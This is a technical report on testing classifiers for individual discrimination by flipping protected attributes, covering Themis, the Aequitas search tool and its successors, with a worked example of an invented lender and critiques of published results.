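# Testing classifiers for individual discrimination by flipping protected attributes: Aequitas and its successors

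## What counts as discrimination against an individual

Fairness testing is software testing that looks for unfair behaviour by running a program and examining its output. The programs are mostly classifiers, which are models, usually learned from past records, that take a description of a person and return a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. A tester can check a classifier for discrimination against an individual by submitting a description, changing only the person's gender, race or age, and submitting it again. If the decision changes, the altered attribute caused the change, since everything else stayed the same. Since 2017, software engineers have built tools that search for such cases automatically, and Aequitas, a tool from 2018, set the pattern for most of them.

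The method appeals to engineers partly because nobody has to know the right answer. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, an independent way to tell whether an output is correct, and loan decisions rarely have one. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) observed in *Fairness Testing*, which introduced a random tester named Themis, that this test only has to compare two outputs that should match, and a mismatch counts as discrimination. They also stressed that discrimination in this sense need not be wrong. A program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs should discriminate between cats and dogs. Somebody has to decide beforehand which attributes should make no difference, because the test cannot determine that.

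### A lender with a known flaw

A small invented lender makes the terms concrete. It describes each applicant by income, savings and region, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and by a group, which is 0 or 1. It approves the loan when

income + savings + 2 × group ≥ 12

and refuses it otherwise. Region plays no part in the rule. Group is the protected attribute, that is, an input that should not affect the decision, and here it plainly does: members of group 1 get two points for nothing.

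Flipping an input means changing the value of one or more protected attributes and leaving every other attribute unchanged. An applicant with income 6, savings 4, region 3 and group 0 has a total of 10, so the lender refuses the loan. Flipping the group raises the total to 12, and the lender approves it. The flip makes no difference for an applicant with income 9 and savings 8, who is always approved, or for one with income 2 and savings 3, who is always refused. It changes the decision only when income and savings add up to 10 or 11.

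| Income + savings | Pairs of income and savings | Decision in group 0 | Decision in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 36 | refuse | refuse |
| 10 or 11 | 19 | refuse | approve |
| 12 or more | 45 | approve | approve |

There are 1,000 combinations of income, savings and region. Each of the 19 income and savings pairs in the middle row occurs with ten regions, so the applicant's group determines the decision in 190 combinations, or 19%. (Counting the two groups separately gives 380 of 2,000 inputs, the same share.) This share is the prevalence of discrimination. Nobody knows it in advance for a real classifier, but here it can be calculated by hand, which makes the lender useful for checking what a search tool does.

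### The definition in Aequitas

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, the paper that introduced Aequitas, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let f be the classifier and P the set of its attributes, some of them protected. The input domain is the set of all combinations of attribute values that the classifier accepts; mathematically it is the product I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ, where Iₖ holds the possible values of attribute k. Now take two inputs I and I′ from that domain. Suppose they differ in every attribute of some non-empty set Q of protected attributes and agree in all the others. Then I is a discriminatory input if

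|f(I) − f(I′)| > γ

where γ, the discrimination threshold, is a number that the tester picks. Many papers say "individual discriminatory instance", or IDI, for the same thing.

The threshold matters when a classifier returns a score instead of a verdict. If f gives a probability of repayment, and the flip moves it from 0.62 to 0.58, the input is discriminatory under a threshold of 0.01 but not under one of 0.05. With yes-or-no outputs the choice is trivial. In their own experiments Udeshi and colleagues coded the two classes as +1 and −1 and set γ to zero, so any change of class counts. (Their account of the experiments has "≥ 0" where the definition has a strict inequality. Taken literally that would make every input discriminatory, so it is presumably a slip.)

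The set Q can contain several protected attributes. If gender and race are both protected, an input is discriminatory when changing gender, race or both shifts the output far enough. With two genders and five races, each input has nine alternatives to compare it with. Because a single large enough shift makes an input discriminatory, protecting more attributes can add discriminatory inputs but never remove any, so counts from experiments with different protected attributes are hard to compare.

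The input domain contains every combination of attribute values, including some that may describe no real person. All of the lender's 2,000 inputs are at least conceivable, but a domain built from census columns also includes a seventeen-year-old widower with a doctorate. If changing the protected attribute of such an input changes the decision, f discriminates, though perhaps no applicant will ever be affected. Galhotra and colleagues therefore separated scores over the full domain from *apparent discrimination*, which is the same measurement over part of the domain, such as applications that resemble those of a bank's real customers. They saw a use for both, since a bank may care only about its customers, but a tester who looks only at realistic inputs can miss discrimination that the full domain would reveal.

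### Comparing rates between groups

Much work on algorithmic discrimination is instead about group fairness, which means that groups fare equally well overall. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list three common versions in a survey also titled *Fairness Testing*, which covers 100 papers. Statistical parity requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group. Equal opportunity requires the same share among those who deserve a favourable decision, such as applicants with good credit. Equalized odds also requires the same share among those who do not deserve one.

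Over its full input domain, the invented lender approves 45% of group 0 and 64% of group 1. The gap of 19 percentage points equals the share of discriminatory inputs because, whenever flipping the group changes the decision, group 1 is the one approved. Galhotra and colleagues proved that over the full domain the gap between groups cannot exceed the share of discriminatory inputs. Both groups contain exactly the same combinations of the other attributes, so one group can have a higher approval rate only if the classifier approves some of those combinations in that group and refuses them in the other.

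The gap can be much smaller. Suppose the lender gives its two points to group 1 in regions 1 to 5 and to group 0 in regions 6 to 10. Each group now has an approval rate of 54.5%, so comparing the rates reveals no problem, but the flip still changes the decision for 19% of the combinations. Galhotra and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the rates also match but a lender picks 30% of one racial group at random and the 30% with the most savings from the other.

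With real applicants, a rule can also pass the flip test yet approve one group more often. If the lender's rule doesn't use group, flipping an applicant's group never changes the decision. But if members of group 1 happen to have larger savings, they will still get more loans, and only comparing approval rates will show it. A proxy such as a postcode can also carry information about the protected attribute into a rule that doesn't use it directly. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

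A well-known toolkit, also named Aequitas and also from 2018, compares rates between groups and does not generate inputs or flip protected attributes. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes this audit tool, which a University of Chicago centre released in May of that year. The user uploads a classifier's decisions, together with the true outcomes where these are known, and names a reference group. The toolkit then divides each group's rates, such as its false positive rate, by those of the reference group. A ratio passes if it lies between τ and 1/τ for a chosen τ. The "80% rule" sets τ at 0.8, so ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass. The invented lender would fail on its approval rates, since 45 divided by 64 is about 0.70.

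The Aequitas of Udeshi and colleagues, by contrast, searches for discriminatory inputs, and the two papers share no authors. People do confuse the two tools. In *How Fair Are We?*, d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues (2024) class the search tool as one that assesses group fairness, in the same passage that describes its search strategies. They also cite its paper in a list of the most adopted fairness toolkits, beside AIF360 and Fairlearn. One would expect the Chicago toolkit there, which they cite separately elsewhere. In the literature on searching for discriminatory inputs, and in the rest of this report, Aequitas means the search tool.

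### Similar people, similar outcomes

Flipping a protected attribute tests a narrow case of individual fairness, an idea Dwork, Hardt and colleagues set out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They were dissatisfied with statistical parity, which requires equal rates between groups, because a firm can satisfy it by interviewing the right number of minority candidates without taking care to invite the strongest ones. The firm can even choose unqualified members of a group on purpose, to build a case for discriminating against that group later.

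Their alternative is that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. Let M be a classifier that assigns to each individual x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. Let d(x, y) measure how different two individuals are for the task at hand, and let D measure how different two distributions are. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of individuals,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

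This is a Lipschitz condition. With two outcomes and the most common choice of D, it means applicants who differ by 0.1 in creditworthiness may differ by at most 0.1 in their chance of a loan. The condition is so demanding that the invented lender would violate it even without its two-point bonus. An applicant with a total of 11 has no chance of a loan and one with a total of 12 is certain to get one, but few people would call them as different as two applicants can be.

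This definition depends on d, the measure of how similar two individuals are. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They conceded that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available was among the hardest parts of their framework.

Flipping avoids the problem by using a crude choice of d. Two inputs that differ only in protected attributes have distance zero, and any other two are far enough apart that the condition places no limit on how much their outputs differ. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition to allow two outputs to differ by up to d(x, y) + τ, where τ is a small constant. If d is zero for flipped pairs and τ equals γ, a violation of this relaxed condition is exactly a discriminatory input in the sense of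 Aequitas. Chen and colleagues make the same connection, saying that when similarity depends only on the non-protected attributes, Dwork's condition comes close to what they call causal fairness, which means passing the flip test.

Flipping the protected attribute cannot capture everything that a better d could. Dwork and colleagues discuss admissions offices that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, on the view that a score understates what those students could do. A suitable d can accommodate this by placing a strong student from one group close to a strong student from the other even though their scores differ, but the flip cannot. If the lender's two points were a deliberate correction of that sort, the test would still report the same 190 combinations, and someone would have to decide whether they are a fault.

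Flipping only the protected attribute also leaves other attributes unchanged, even if they might have been different had the person belonged to another group. A woman's employment record, for instance, may have been affected by her sex. Counterfactual fairness, another definition in the survey by Chen and colleagues, requires the tester to change those dependent attributes too, but the tester must then know how the attributes cause one another. Nearly all the search tools for tabular data in the survey flip only the protected attribute.

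Another difference is that Aequitas searches the set of all possible encodings of individuals. Dwork and colleagues wrote their condition for the much smaller set of real individuals, and said expressly that they did not mean the larger set.

### What testers can see, and what they test on

A black-box tester can submit any input but sees only the output. To find the invented lender's bonus for group 1, such a tester would have to try different applicants. A white-box tester can also use the model's internals. For the lender, this means reading the formula, which includes the term "2 × group". For a neural network, whose formula may have millions of terms, it usually means computing gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each attribute and so help the tester choose which inputs to try next. Of the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 53% use black-box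 methods and 47% use white-box methods, though they count access to the training data as white-box too. They explain the preference for black-box methods by noting that the systems most worth testing make decisions about people, and that privacy or legal policy often keeps the internals of these systems closed.

The experiments rely heavily on a few public datasets. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's census income dataset, *Adult* (1996), has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has 1,000 loans from the 1970s and is used to tell good credit risks from bad ones. Bank Marketing, which the survey lists with 30,488 records, is used to predict whether a customer will take out a deposit, and its protected attribute is age. Of the 100 papers in the survey, 49 study income prediction, 33 study credit risk and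 24 study deposits, and 89 treat sex or gender as a protected attribute.

According to the notes to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition, the widely used version of German Credit has severe errors in its coding information. The data combine sex and marital status in a single attribute, and single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. The survey by Chen and colleagues nevertheless lists sex as the dataset's protected attribute. An experiment that flips "gender" in German Credit therefore changes a code that does not identify an applicant as a man or a woman.

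## Random sampling and Themis, 2017

A tester could check all 2,000 inputs of the invented lender in a moment, but real classifiers can accept far more. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ distinct inputs, and checking the largest set would take about 130 years at a million tests a second. Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced in 2017, therefore tests a random sample and reports a margin of error, as an opinion poll does.

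### Two scores

Themis can report two scores for any set of attributes the tester picks. The causal discrimination score is the prevalence of discriminatory inputs when those attributes are treated as protected. It is 19% for the invented lender and its group attribute. The group discrimination score is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates among groups of inputs with the same values for those attributes. If the set contains race and age bracket, each combination of the two is a group.

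Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, their description of version 2.0 of the tool, demonstrate both scores on a small loan program with a peculiar rule. With three income brackets, it works like this:

| Income | Green or orange applicants | Applicants of other races |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | deny | approve |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | approve | deny |
| Over $100,000 | approve | approve |

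The program approves each race in two of the three brackets, though not the same two for every race, so the true group score for race is zero. But race changes the decision in two of the three brackets, so the true causal score is 66.7%, which Themis estimated at 66.9%. Themis also lists the pairs of applicants behind the score, such as an orange applicant whom the program approves and an otherwise identical blue one whom it refuses, so a programmer can trace both through the code.

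### How Themis takes a measurement

The tester supplies the program, a schema listing the values each attribute can take, the attributes to test, a confidence level and a permitted error. Numbers such as age have to go into brackets first. To estimate the causal score, Themis then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws an input at random, with every allowed value of each attribute equally likely.
2. It runs the program on that input, and then on versions with other values of the protected attributes, until an output differs or no versions are left.
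3. If an output differed, it counts the draw as a find.
4. After a minimum number of draws, it calculates the share of finds, p, and the margin of error. It stops if the margin is below the permitted error and otherwise returns to step 1.

The margin of error after r draws is

z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

where z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99%). For the group score, Themis fixes the protected values, draws the other attributes at random to estimate that group's approval rate, and repeats this for each group. It also stores every output, so it never runs the same input twice.

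The formula doesn't include the size of the input domain. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, 664 draws are enough to bring the margin of error below five percentage points at 99% confidence for a domain of any size. The invented lender would need about 409 draws.

The stopping rule can stop sampling too early. If Themis has found no discrimination, p is zero, so the margin of error is also zero and sampling stops at the minimum number of draws. Suppose the minimum were 30 draws and the true prevalence 10%. Themis would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of finding no discrimination and reporting a score of zero. That score would be off by ten percentage points, despite a stated error below five points with 99% confidence. A larger minimum makes this failure rare.

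Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, criticize Themis more generally for giving no formal guarantee, since it relies on a statistical approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit, and for not correcting for running many tests. They also explain that the standard bounds on sampling error assume a number of draws fixed in advance. A tool that stops once its running result looks precise enough needs wider bounds, which hold at every point where it might stop. Their tool, VeriFair, uses such bounds. It took 697 seconds to check a fairness property of a neural network with about 16 million parameters, with a one in ten billion chance of a wrong answer. It may never stop if the network only just meets the fairness requirement, because no finite sample can then show whether it does. *Certifying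 Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* applies the same general approach to language models, sampling sets of prompts that differ by demographic group and bounding the probability of unbiased responses.

### Choosing which attributes to test

A tester who doesn't know which attributes matter may want to find every set of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. Thirteen attributes form 8,191 non-empty sets, and measuring each one would be slow. Themis starts with single attributes, then measures pairs, then triples, and skips any set that contains a smaller set already over the threshold.

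Skipping is safe because adding attributes to a set can never lower either score. For the causal score, this is because protecting more attributes never removes a discriminatory input. For the group score, adding an attribute splits each group into smaller ones. The original group's approval rate is an average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part has a rate as high and at least one has a rate as low. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can therefore only stay the same or grow. However, the proof applies to true scores, and Themis only estimates them. If sampling error pushes a set over the threshold, Themis also skips every larger set containing it.

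Galhotra and colleagues measured how much pruning reduces the number of tests, using a threshold of 75%, a permitted error of five percentage points and 99% confidence. On average, pruning divided the number of tests by 2,849 for the group score and by 148 for the causal score. A few very large reductions dominate these averages. The geometric means are 151 and 26, and for some classifiers pruning removed less than a fifth of the tests. Pruning helps most when small sets of attributes already exceed the threshold, which happens more often in software that discriminates heavily. For one decision tree, lowering the threshold from 70% to 60% reduced the number of tests from 3,413 to 10.

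### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested eight systems in twenty configurations, all trained on the Adult or German Credit data. No bank or employer used any of these configurations. Four of the systems were standard classifiers from a machine learning library. Researchers had designed the other four to avoid discrimination, for instance by changing how a decision tree chooses its splits or by rebalancing the training data.

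These are some of the results on the census data:

| Classifier | Designed not to discriminate by | Race, group score | Race, causal score | Gender, group score | Gender, causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified decision tree | gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Modified decision tree | race | 2.28% | 1.78% | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| Modified naive Bayes | gender | 2.43% | 2.91% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
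| Modified naive Bayes | race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Standard decision tree | nothing | 0.11% | 0.05% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The best-known result, in the first row, is for a decision tree trained with a method meant to give men and women equal approval rates. Flipping gender changed the tree's decision for 11% of inputs, but the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out, so the approval rates differed by only half a percentage point. The same tree discriminated by race on 38% of inputs. The naive Bayes classifier in the fourth row was almost neutral on race but discriminated by gender on about a third of inputs. Most of the standard classifiers had lower discrimination scores than the ones designed for fairness, with logistic regression as the exception.

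The scores are estimates. Over the full domain, a group score cannot exceed the causal score, but in three rows of the table it does for race or gender, presumably because of sampling error. In a second experiment, the first tree's causal score for race was 36.6% instead of 38.4%. Differences of a point or two between classifiers therefore mean little. The modified decision tree was the one system whose original code Galhotra and colleagues could not obtain, so they rewrote it and checked that their version reproduced its designers' published results.

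The paper's most dramatic result is the standard decision tree's causal score of 98.1% for country of birth and race together, compared with 0.05% for race alone. The census data list about forty countries and five races, so each input belongs to a family of about 200 versions that differ only in these two attributes. If the tree decides differently for even one version, all 200 count as discriminatory. The 98.1% score therefore means that almost every family contains some disagreement, which is a much weaker claim than that country or race usually affects the decision.

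The scores also give equal weight to every combination of values, however rare. *FairLay-ML* (2023) raises this as a concern about Themis, since uniform draws are unlikely to resemble a real population. In its experiments, however, Themis broadly agreed with a measure that uses labelled data. In 20 of 24 comparisons, Themis gave the higher group score to the model that the other measure rated less fair. A tester who wants scores for realistic applicants can supply a set of applications for Themis to use instead. Themis then reports no confidence level, because the quality of the result depends on the choice of applications.

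### How many draws it takes

Finding a single discriminatory input by random sampling is usually cheap. If the prevalence is p, one draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one find is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of inputs are discriminatory, 299 random draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a small prevalence p, reaching the same chance takes about 3/p draws.

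| Prevalence | Draws for a 95% chance of one find | Draws for a 99% chance | Average draws to collect 1,000 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (the invented lender) | 15 | 22 | 5,263 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 100,000 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 | 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 10,000,000 |

Udeshi and colleagues use the same calculation to justify starting Aequitas with a random search. They plot the chance of finding a discriminatory input at 1% prevalence, where 1,000 draws almost always find one, and write that uniform sampling will very probably find a discriminatory input if one exists. That claim is too strong, because at 0.01% prevalence, 1,000 draws find one less than 10% of the time.

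The formula also applies when a search finds nothing. If 300 random draws turn up no discriminatory input, a prevalence of 1% or more is implausible at the 95% level. This is useful evidence, but a prevalence just under 1% would still mean almost ten million discriminatory inputs in a domain of a billion.

The share of random draws that are finds, p, also estimates the prevalence. For n draws, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) to either side of p. A thousand draws on the invented lender would produce about 190 finds and an interval of roughly 16.6% to 21.4%. If the prevalence were 0.2%, a thousand draws would produce about two finds, and the interval would start below zero. Estimating the prevalence of rare discrimination requires a much larger sample or a formula suited to small counts.

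Aequitas gets its larger sample by repeatedly drawing 1,000 inputs, recording the percentage that are discriminatory, and averaging the percentages. Udeshi and colleagues justify this with the law of large numbers, by which such an average approaches the true value as the number of repetitions grows. In their plot, the average settles after 400 rounds. Because every round has the same size, averaging 400 of them gives the same result as taking the percentage of discriminatory inputs in a single sample of 400,000. At a prevalence of 0.2%, that would give an interval of about 0.19% to 0.21%. Some of their published intervals are much wider. One classifier has an estimate of 0.33% and an interval from 0.14% to 0.51%, about ten times as wide as 400,000 draws would produce, so it must come from fewer draws or a different calculation.

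Random sampling requires a lot of computation when the tester wants many discriminatory inputs, for example to add to the training data in the hope of repairing the classifier. At a prevalence of 0.2%, finding one such input takes 500 draws on average, so finding 10,000 takes five million, and each draw means running the classifier at least twice. When Udeshi and colleagues compared random search with Aequitas, random search found discriminatory inputs in as few as 0.18% of its draws.

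Random sampling takes as many draws, on average, to find the thousandth discriminatory applicant as the first, because each draw ignores the results of earlier ones. Those results would help in searching the invented lender's domain. For example, an applicant with income 6, savings 4 and region 3 is discriminatory. Changing one of these attributes by a single step, up or down, gives six neighbouring applicants, and four of them are also discriminatory, compared with 19% of the whole domain.

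## Aequitas and its two-phase search, 2018

Aequitas uses each discriminatory input it finds as a starting point for finding more. Its global search draws inputs at random from the whole input domain, much as Themis does, and keeps the discriminatory ones. Its local search then changes these seeds one non-protected attribute at a time, by a single step, and tests each result. Chen and colleagues call it the first fairness testing approach with a two-phase search, and *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) also credits it with pioneering the combination. Many later tools kept the two phases but changed the search methods used in them.

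The search is black-box. The user supplies the range of each attribute, names the protected ones and sets the discrimination threshold γ. (An optional module that retrains the model on the inputs found also needs the training data.)

### Global search

Udeshi and colleagues set out the global search as Algorithm 1 of their paper. It repeats three steps a fixed number of times:

1. Draw an input I at random from the input domain.
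2. Build the set of all versions of I that share its non-protected values, one for each combination of protected values.
3. Run the classifier on these versions. If any two outputs differ by more than γ, add I to the list of seeds.

Step 2 is exhaustive but cheap, because protected attributes are few and usually have few values.

Suppose the first applicant drawn for the invented lender has income 5, savings 5, region 5 and group 1. Flipping the group changes the decision, so the applicant becomes a seed.

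Step 3 is slightly looser than the paper's definition, which compares the drawn input with its alternatives. Suppose a classifier scores three versions of an applicant at 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62, and the threshold is 0.1. The lowest and highest scores differ by 0.12, so Aequitas records the applicant whichever version it drew. But the middle version's score differs from each of the others by only 0.06, so that version is not discriminatory under the paper's definition. With yes-or-no outputs the two rules agree, because if any two versions get different decisions, every version gets a different decision from at least one other.

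### Local search

The local search makes perturbations. A perturbation adds δ, which is either −1 or +1, to one non-protected attribute and leaves all the others as they were. Two tables of probabilities determine which perturbation comes next. σpr[p] is the probability of picking attribute p, and σv[p] is the probability of moving p down once the search has picked it. Algorithm 2 uses them as follows:

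1. Before the first seed, give every non-protected attribute the same σpr and set every σv to 0.5.
2. Take the next seed as the current input I.
3. Pick an attribute p with probability σpr[p].
4. Choose δ = −1 with probability σv[p], and δ = +1 otherwise.
5. Replace the value of p in I with that value plus δ.
6. Run the classifier on every version of the new I with different protected values. If any two outputs differ by more than γ, add I to the results.
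7. Update the probabilities, and go back to step 3 until this seed has had its fixed number of steps. Then go back to step 2.

Step 5 overwrites the input, so each perturbation starts from the result of the previous one, and the search can move far from its seed. It continues from the changed input even if the change ended the discrimination.

Step 1 runs once, before the loop over seeds, so what the search learns about attributes and directions from one seed carries over to the next.

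Step 6 guarantees that the results contain no false positives, in the narrow sense that the classifier gave different answers to two versions of every input on the list.

### Three ways to choose the next step

The three versions of Aequitas differ only in step 7. The random version never changes either table, so it picks attributes and directions evenly throughout. The semi-directed version updates σv, the table of directions, by the rule in Algorithm 3:

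| | New input is discriminatory | New input is not discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
| The search moved p down | raise σv[p] by Δv | lower σv[p] by Δv |
| The search moved p up | lower σv[p] by Δv | raise σv[p] by Δv |

The rule keeps σv[p] between 0 and 1. A success makes the same direction more likely the next time the search picks that attribute, and a failure makes the opposite direction more likely.

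The fully-directed version, Algorithm 4, applies the same rule and also updates σpr, but only when the new input is discriminatory. It adds Δpr to σpr[p] and then divides every entry in σpr by the new sum, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

Udeshi and colleagues set both Δv and Δpr to 0.001 after trying a few values. They warn that a large step can overshoot and miss some discriminatory region, while a very small step makes the directed versions behave like the random version.

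Each update changes a direction probability by 0.001, so moving from 0.5 to certainty takes 500 updates in the same direction. In the published code for the semi-directed version, *Aequitas_Semi_Directed_Sklearn.py*, each seed gets 1,000 steps and each input has thirteen attributes, so the search picks a given attribute about 77 times per seed. One seed can therefore move that attribute's direction probability from 0.5 to about 0.58 at most. The search would learn very little if it reset the probability tables for each seed.

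### Five steps from one seed

The lender has three non-protected attributes, so each starts with a σpr of 0.3333. Four of the seed's six neighbours are discriminatory. Raising income or savings brings their sum to 11, and moving region up or down leaves it at 10. Lowering income or savings brings the sum to 9, so those two neighbours are not discriminatory.

This is one possible start to a fully-directed walk:

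| Step | Change | Income, savings, region | Income + savings | Discriminatory | σv of the changed attribute | σpr of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (seed) | 5, 5, 5 | 10 | yes | | 0.3333 |
| 1 | region +1 | 5, 5, 6 | 10 | yes | 0.499 | 0.3340 |
| 2 | income +1 | 6, 5, 6 | 11 | yes | 0.499 | 0.3337 |
| 3 | income +1 | 7, 5, 6 | 12 | no | 0.500 | 0.3337 |
| 4 | region −1 | 7, 5, 5 | 12 | no | 0.498 | 0.3337 |
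| 5 | savings −1 | 7, 4, 5 | 11 | yes | 0.501 | 0.3333 |

In step 1, region's σpr rises to 0.3343, and dividing by the new sum of 1.001 reduces it to 0.3340. Its share falls again when changes to income and then savings succeed. Step 3 moves the walk out of the discriminatory band and into an area where both groups get the loan, and step 4 tests another applicant in that area. Step 5 returns the walk to the band by chance.

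If the probabilities stay even, as in the random version, the chance of landing on a discriminatory applicant is 67% at the first step, 56% at the second, 43% at the fourth and about 29% at the tenth. By the fortieth, it is within a percentage point of 19%, the chance for a random draw. The walk gradually loses the advantage of its starting point because an unbiased walk that stays put when it would leave the domain eventually visits every combination equally often.

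The invented lender has a tiny domain, and a walk through a larger one takes longer to lose that advantage. An attribute that moves 77 times at random typically ends about nine steps (√77) from its starting value, which is more than enough to cross the range of an attribute with five values, such as race, but not one with a hundred.

### Why neighbours might be alike

Udeshi and colleagues explain the local search by robustness, the property that a small change to a model's input barely changes its output:

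f(i) ≈ f(i + δ)

Robustness explains why a discriminatory input has discriminatory neighbours only if the model is robust at both versions of the input. Suppose a man and a woman with otherwise identical records get different decisions, and the search moves the same attribute of both by one step. If neither decision changes, the two decisions still differ, so the new input is also discriminatory.

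Robustness is hard to count on near discriminatory inputs. A classifier that uses gender has, in effect, one boundary between approval and refusal for men and another for women, and the discriminatory inputs lie between the two. If the gap is narrow, all of them are close to a boundary, where small changes are most likely to alter a decision. An ordinary model can therefore be robust over nearly all of its domain but not near the discriminatory inputs, where Aequitas depends on robustness.

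If the lender's bonus for group 1 were one point instead of two, only applicants whose income and savings add up to 11 would be discriminatory inputs, and any change to either would end the discrimination. Only the two steps that change region would still succeed. That success rate, two in six, is higher than the 10% prevalence among all inputs, but only because region doesn't affect the lender's decisions. When a real model barely uses some of its attributes, many such steps will succeed, and each one will add another input to the results without revealing anything new about the model.

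The argument also depends on a step of one being a small change, which is reasonable for age in years. But the census data also include occupation and country of birth, which a program has to number before it can add 1 to them. Consecutive countries on the list may have nothing in common, so the model's outputs for them need not be similar.

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to change a model's answer. Udeshi and colleagues argue that they are not a concern because they fill only a small part of the domain and because Aequitas becomes less likely to explore a region where it has found no discrimination. The algorithms don't support the second reason. Both tables hold one number per attribute and don't record where in the domain a step took place, so the search can learn to avoid an attribute or a direction, but not a region.

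### Preferences that ignore position

The same gap in the tables limits what the directed versions can learn. For the invented lender, the right direction to change income depends on the applicant's current income and savings. If they add up to 10, a step up succeeds and a step down fails, and if they add up to 11, the reverse is true. The directed versions use the single number σv[income] in both cases.

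At a sum of 10, a step up succeeds and a step down fails, and both outcomes lower σv[income]. At a sum of 11, either step raises it. The value of σv[income] therefore depends on how much time the walk has spent on each side of the band. Over a long walk the two effects largely cancel, so the semi-directed version learns almost nothing useful about income or savings here.

With region, the search can learn a false bias toward one direction. Every region step inside the band succeeds, so each step makes its own direction more likely. A few more upward steps than downward ones early on can produce a strong bias toward moving up, even though moving down would have worked equally well. The walk then ends up at region 10, where further upward steps produce nothing new.

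A fixed preference helps when discrimination occurs only at one end of an attribute's range. If a classifier treated men and women differently only at high incomes, increasing income would help the search from almost any starting point.

The attribute table suits the lender better. Inside the band, region steps always succeed and income or savings steps succeed about half the time, so σpr shifts towards region. But Algorithm 4 does not penalise failure. If the walk leaves the band after this shift, it will keep taking region steps, which are useless there, until an income or savings step brings it back or the next seed begins. Region also has only ten values, so successful region steps soon produce applicants already on the list.

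### The experiment

Udeshi and colleagues trained six classifiers on about 32,000 of the census records. Gender was the only protected attribute, and they say the results may not carry over to others. Four of the classifiers are standard models from the Python library scikit-learn: a support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary that best separates the two classes; a small neural network; a decision tree; and a random forest, which combines many trees. The fifth is an ensemble of the forest and the tree. The sixth is Fair SVM, which other researchers designed to limit discrimination.

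The table gives the hit rate, which is the share of generated inputs that turned out to be discriminatory, and the time each search took to generate 10,000 of them:

| Classifier | Random sampling | Aequitas random | Semi-directed | Fully directed | Time, random sampling | Time, fully directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45% | 39.4% | 65.2% | 70.32% | 1,590 s | 228 s |
| SVM | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.57% | 1.22% | 7,160 s | 2,190 s |
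| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.15% | 2.39% | 2.90% | 6,157 s | 208 s |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.31% | 21.72% | 34.98% | 9,563 s | 1,145 s |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 2.33% | 2.89% | 6.65% | 1,035 s | 254 s |
| Ensemble | 8.23% | 22.34% | 36.08% | 37.9% | 6,369 s | 989 s |

The fully-directed version had the highest hit rate on all six classifiers. Udeshi and colleagues report that it beat random sampling by a factor of 9.6 on average and 20.4 at most. Fair SVM and the decision tree account for much of that average, and the factors for the other four lie between 4.2 and 8.4. Random sampling stands in for Themis, which is a little unfair because Themis is meant to estimate how common discrimination is, and a high hit rate near inputs already known to be discriminatory doesn't help with that.

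Much of the improvement comes from searching near discriminatory inputs that have already been found. The random version of Aequitas, which learns nothing, had about five times the hit rate of random sampling on average. Learning directions raised the hit rate by a further 31% on average, but by only 8% for the SVM and 11% for the neural network. Fair SVM gained the most from this, perhaps because its discriminatory inputs lie towards one end of the range of some attributes. Learning attributes as well added 56% on average, with the largest gains for the decision tree and the SVM, whose hit rates more than doubled.

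These percentages are calculated from the hit rates in the table and differ from those in the paper's text. According to the text, the semi-directed version was on average 46.7% better than the random version, and the fully-directed version was 29.5% better than the semi-directed one. Both figures are the gain divided by the new hit rate, rather than by the old one as is usual. The decision tree's rise from 2.89% to 6.65% is therefore reported as a 56.56% improvement, although the new rate is 2.3 times the old. The 46.7% figure is also mislabelled. It matches a comparison of the fully-directed version with the random one, so the paper overstates the gain from learning directions alone.

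The hit rates are mixed evidence for the robustness premise. If neighbouring inputs were generally treated alike, most inputs close to a discriminatory one should also be discriminatory. Most of the inputs generated by the directed searches were discriminatory for Fair SVM, but for the SVM, the neural network and the decision tree, at most 7% of the inputs generated by any version were. Discriminatory inputs for these three classifiers may lie in bands so thin that a single step leaves them, or the first few steps may often find discriminatory inputs before the search moves too far away. The published hit rates combine early and late steps, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

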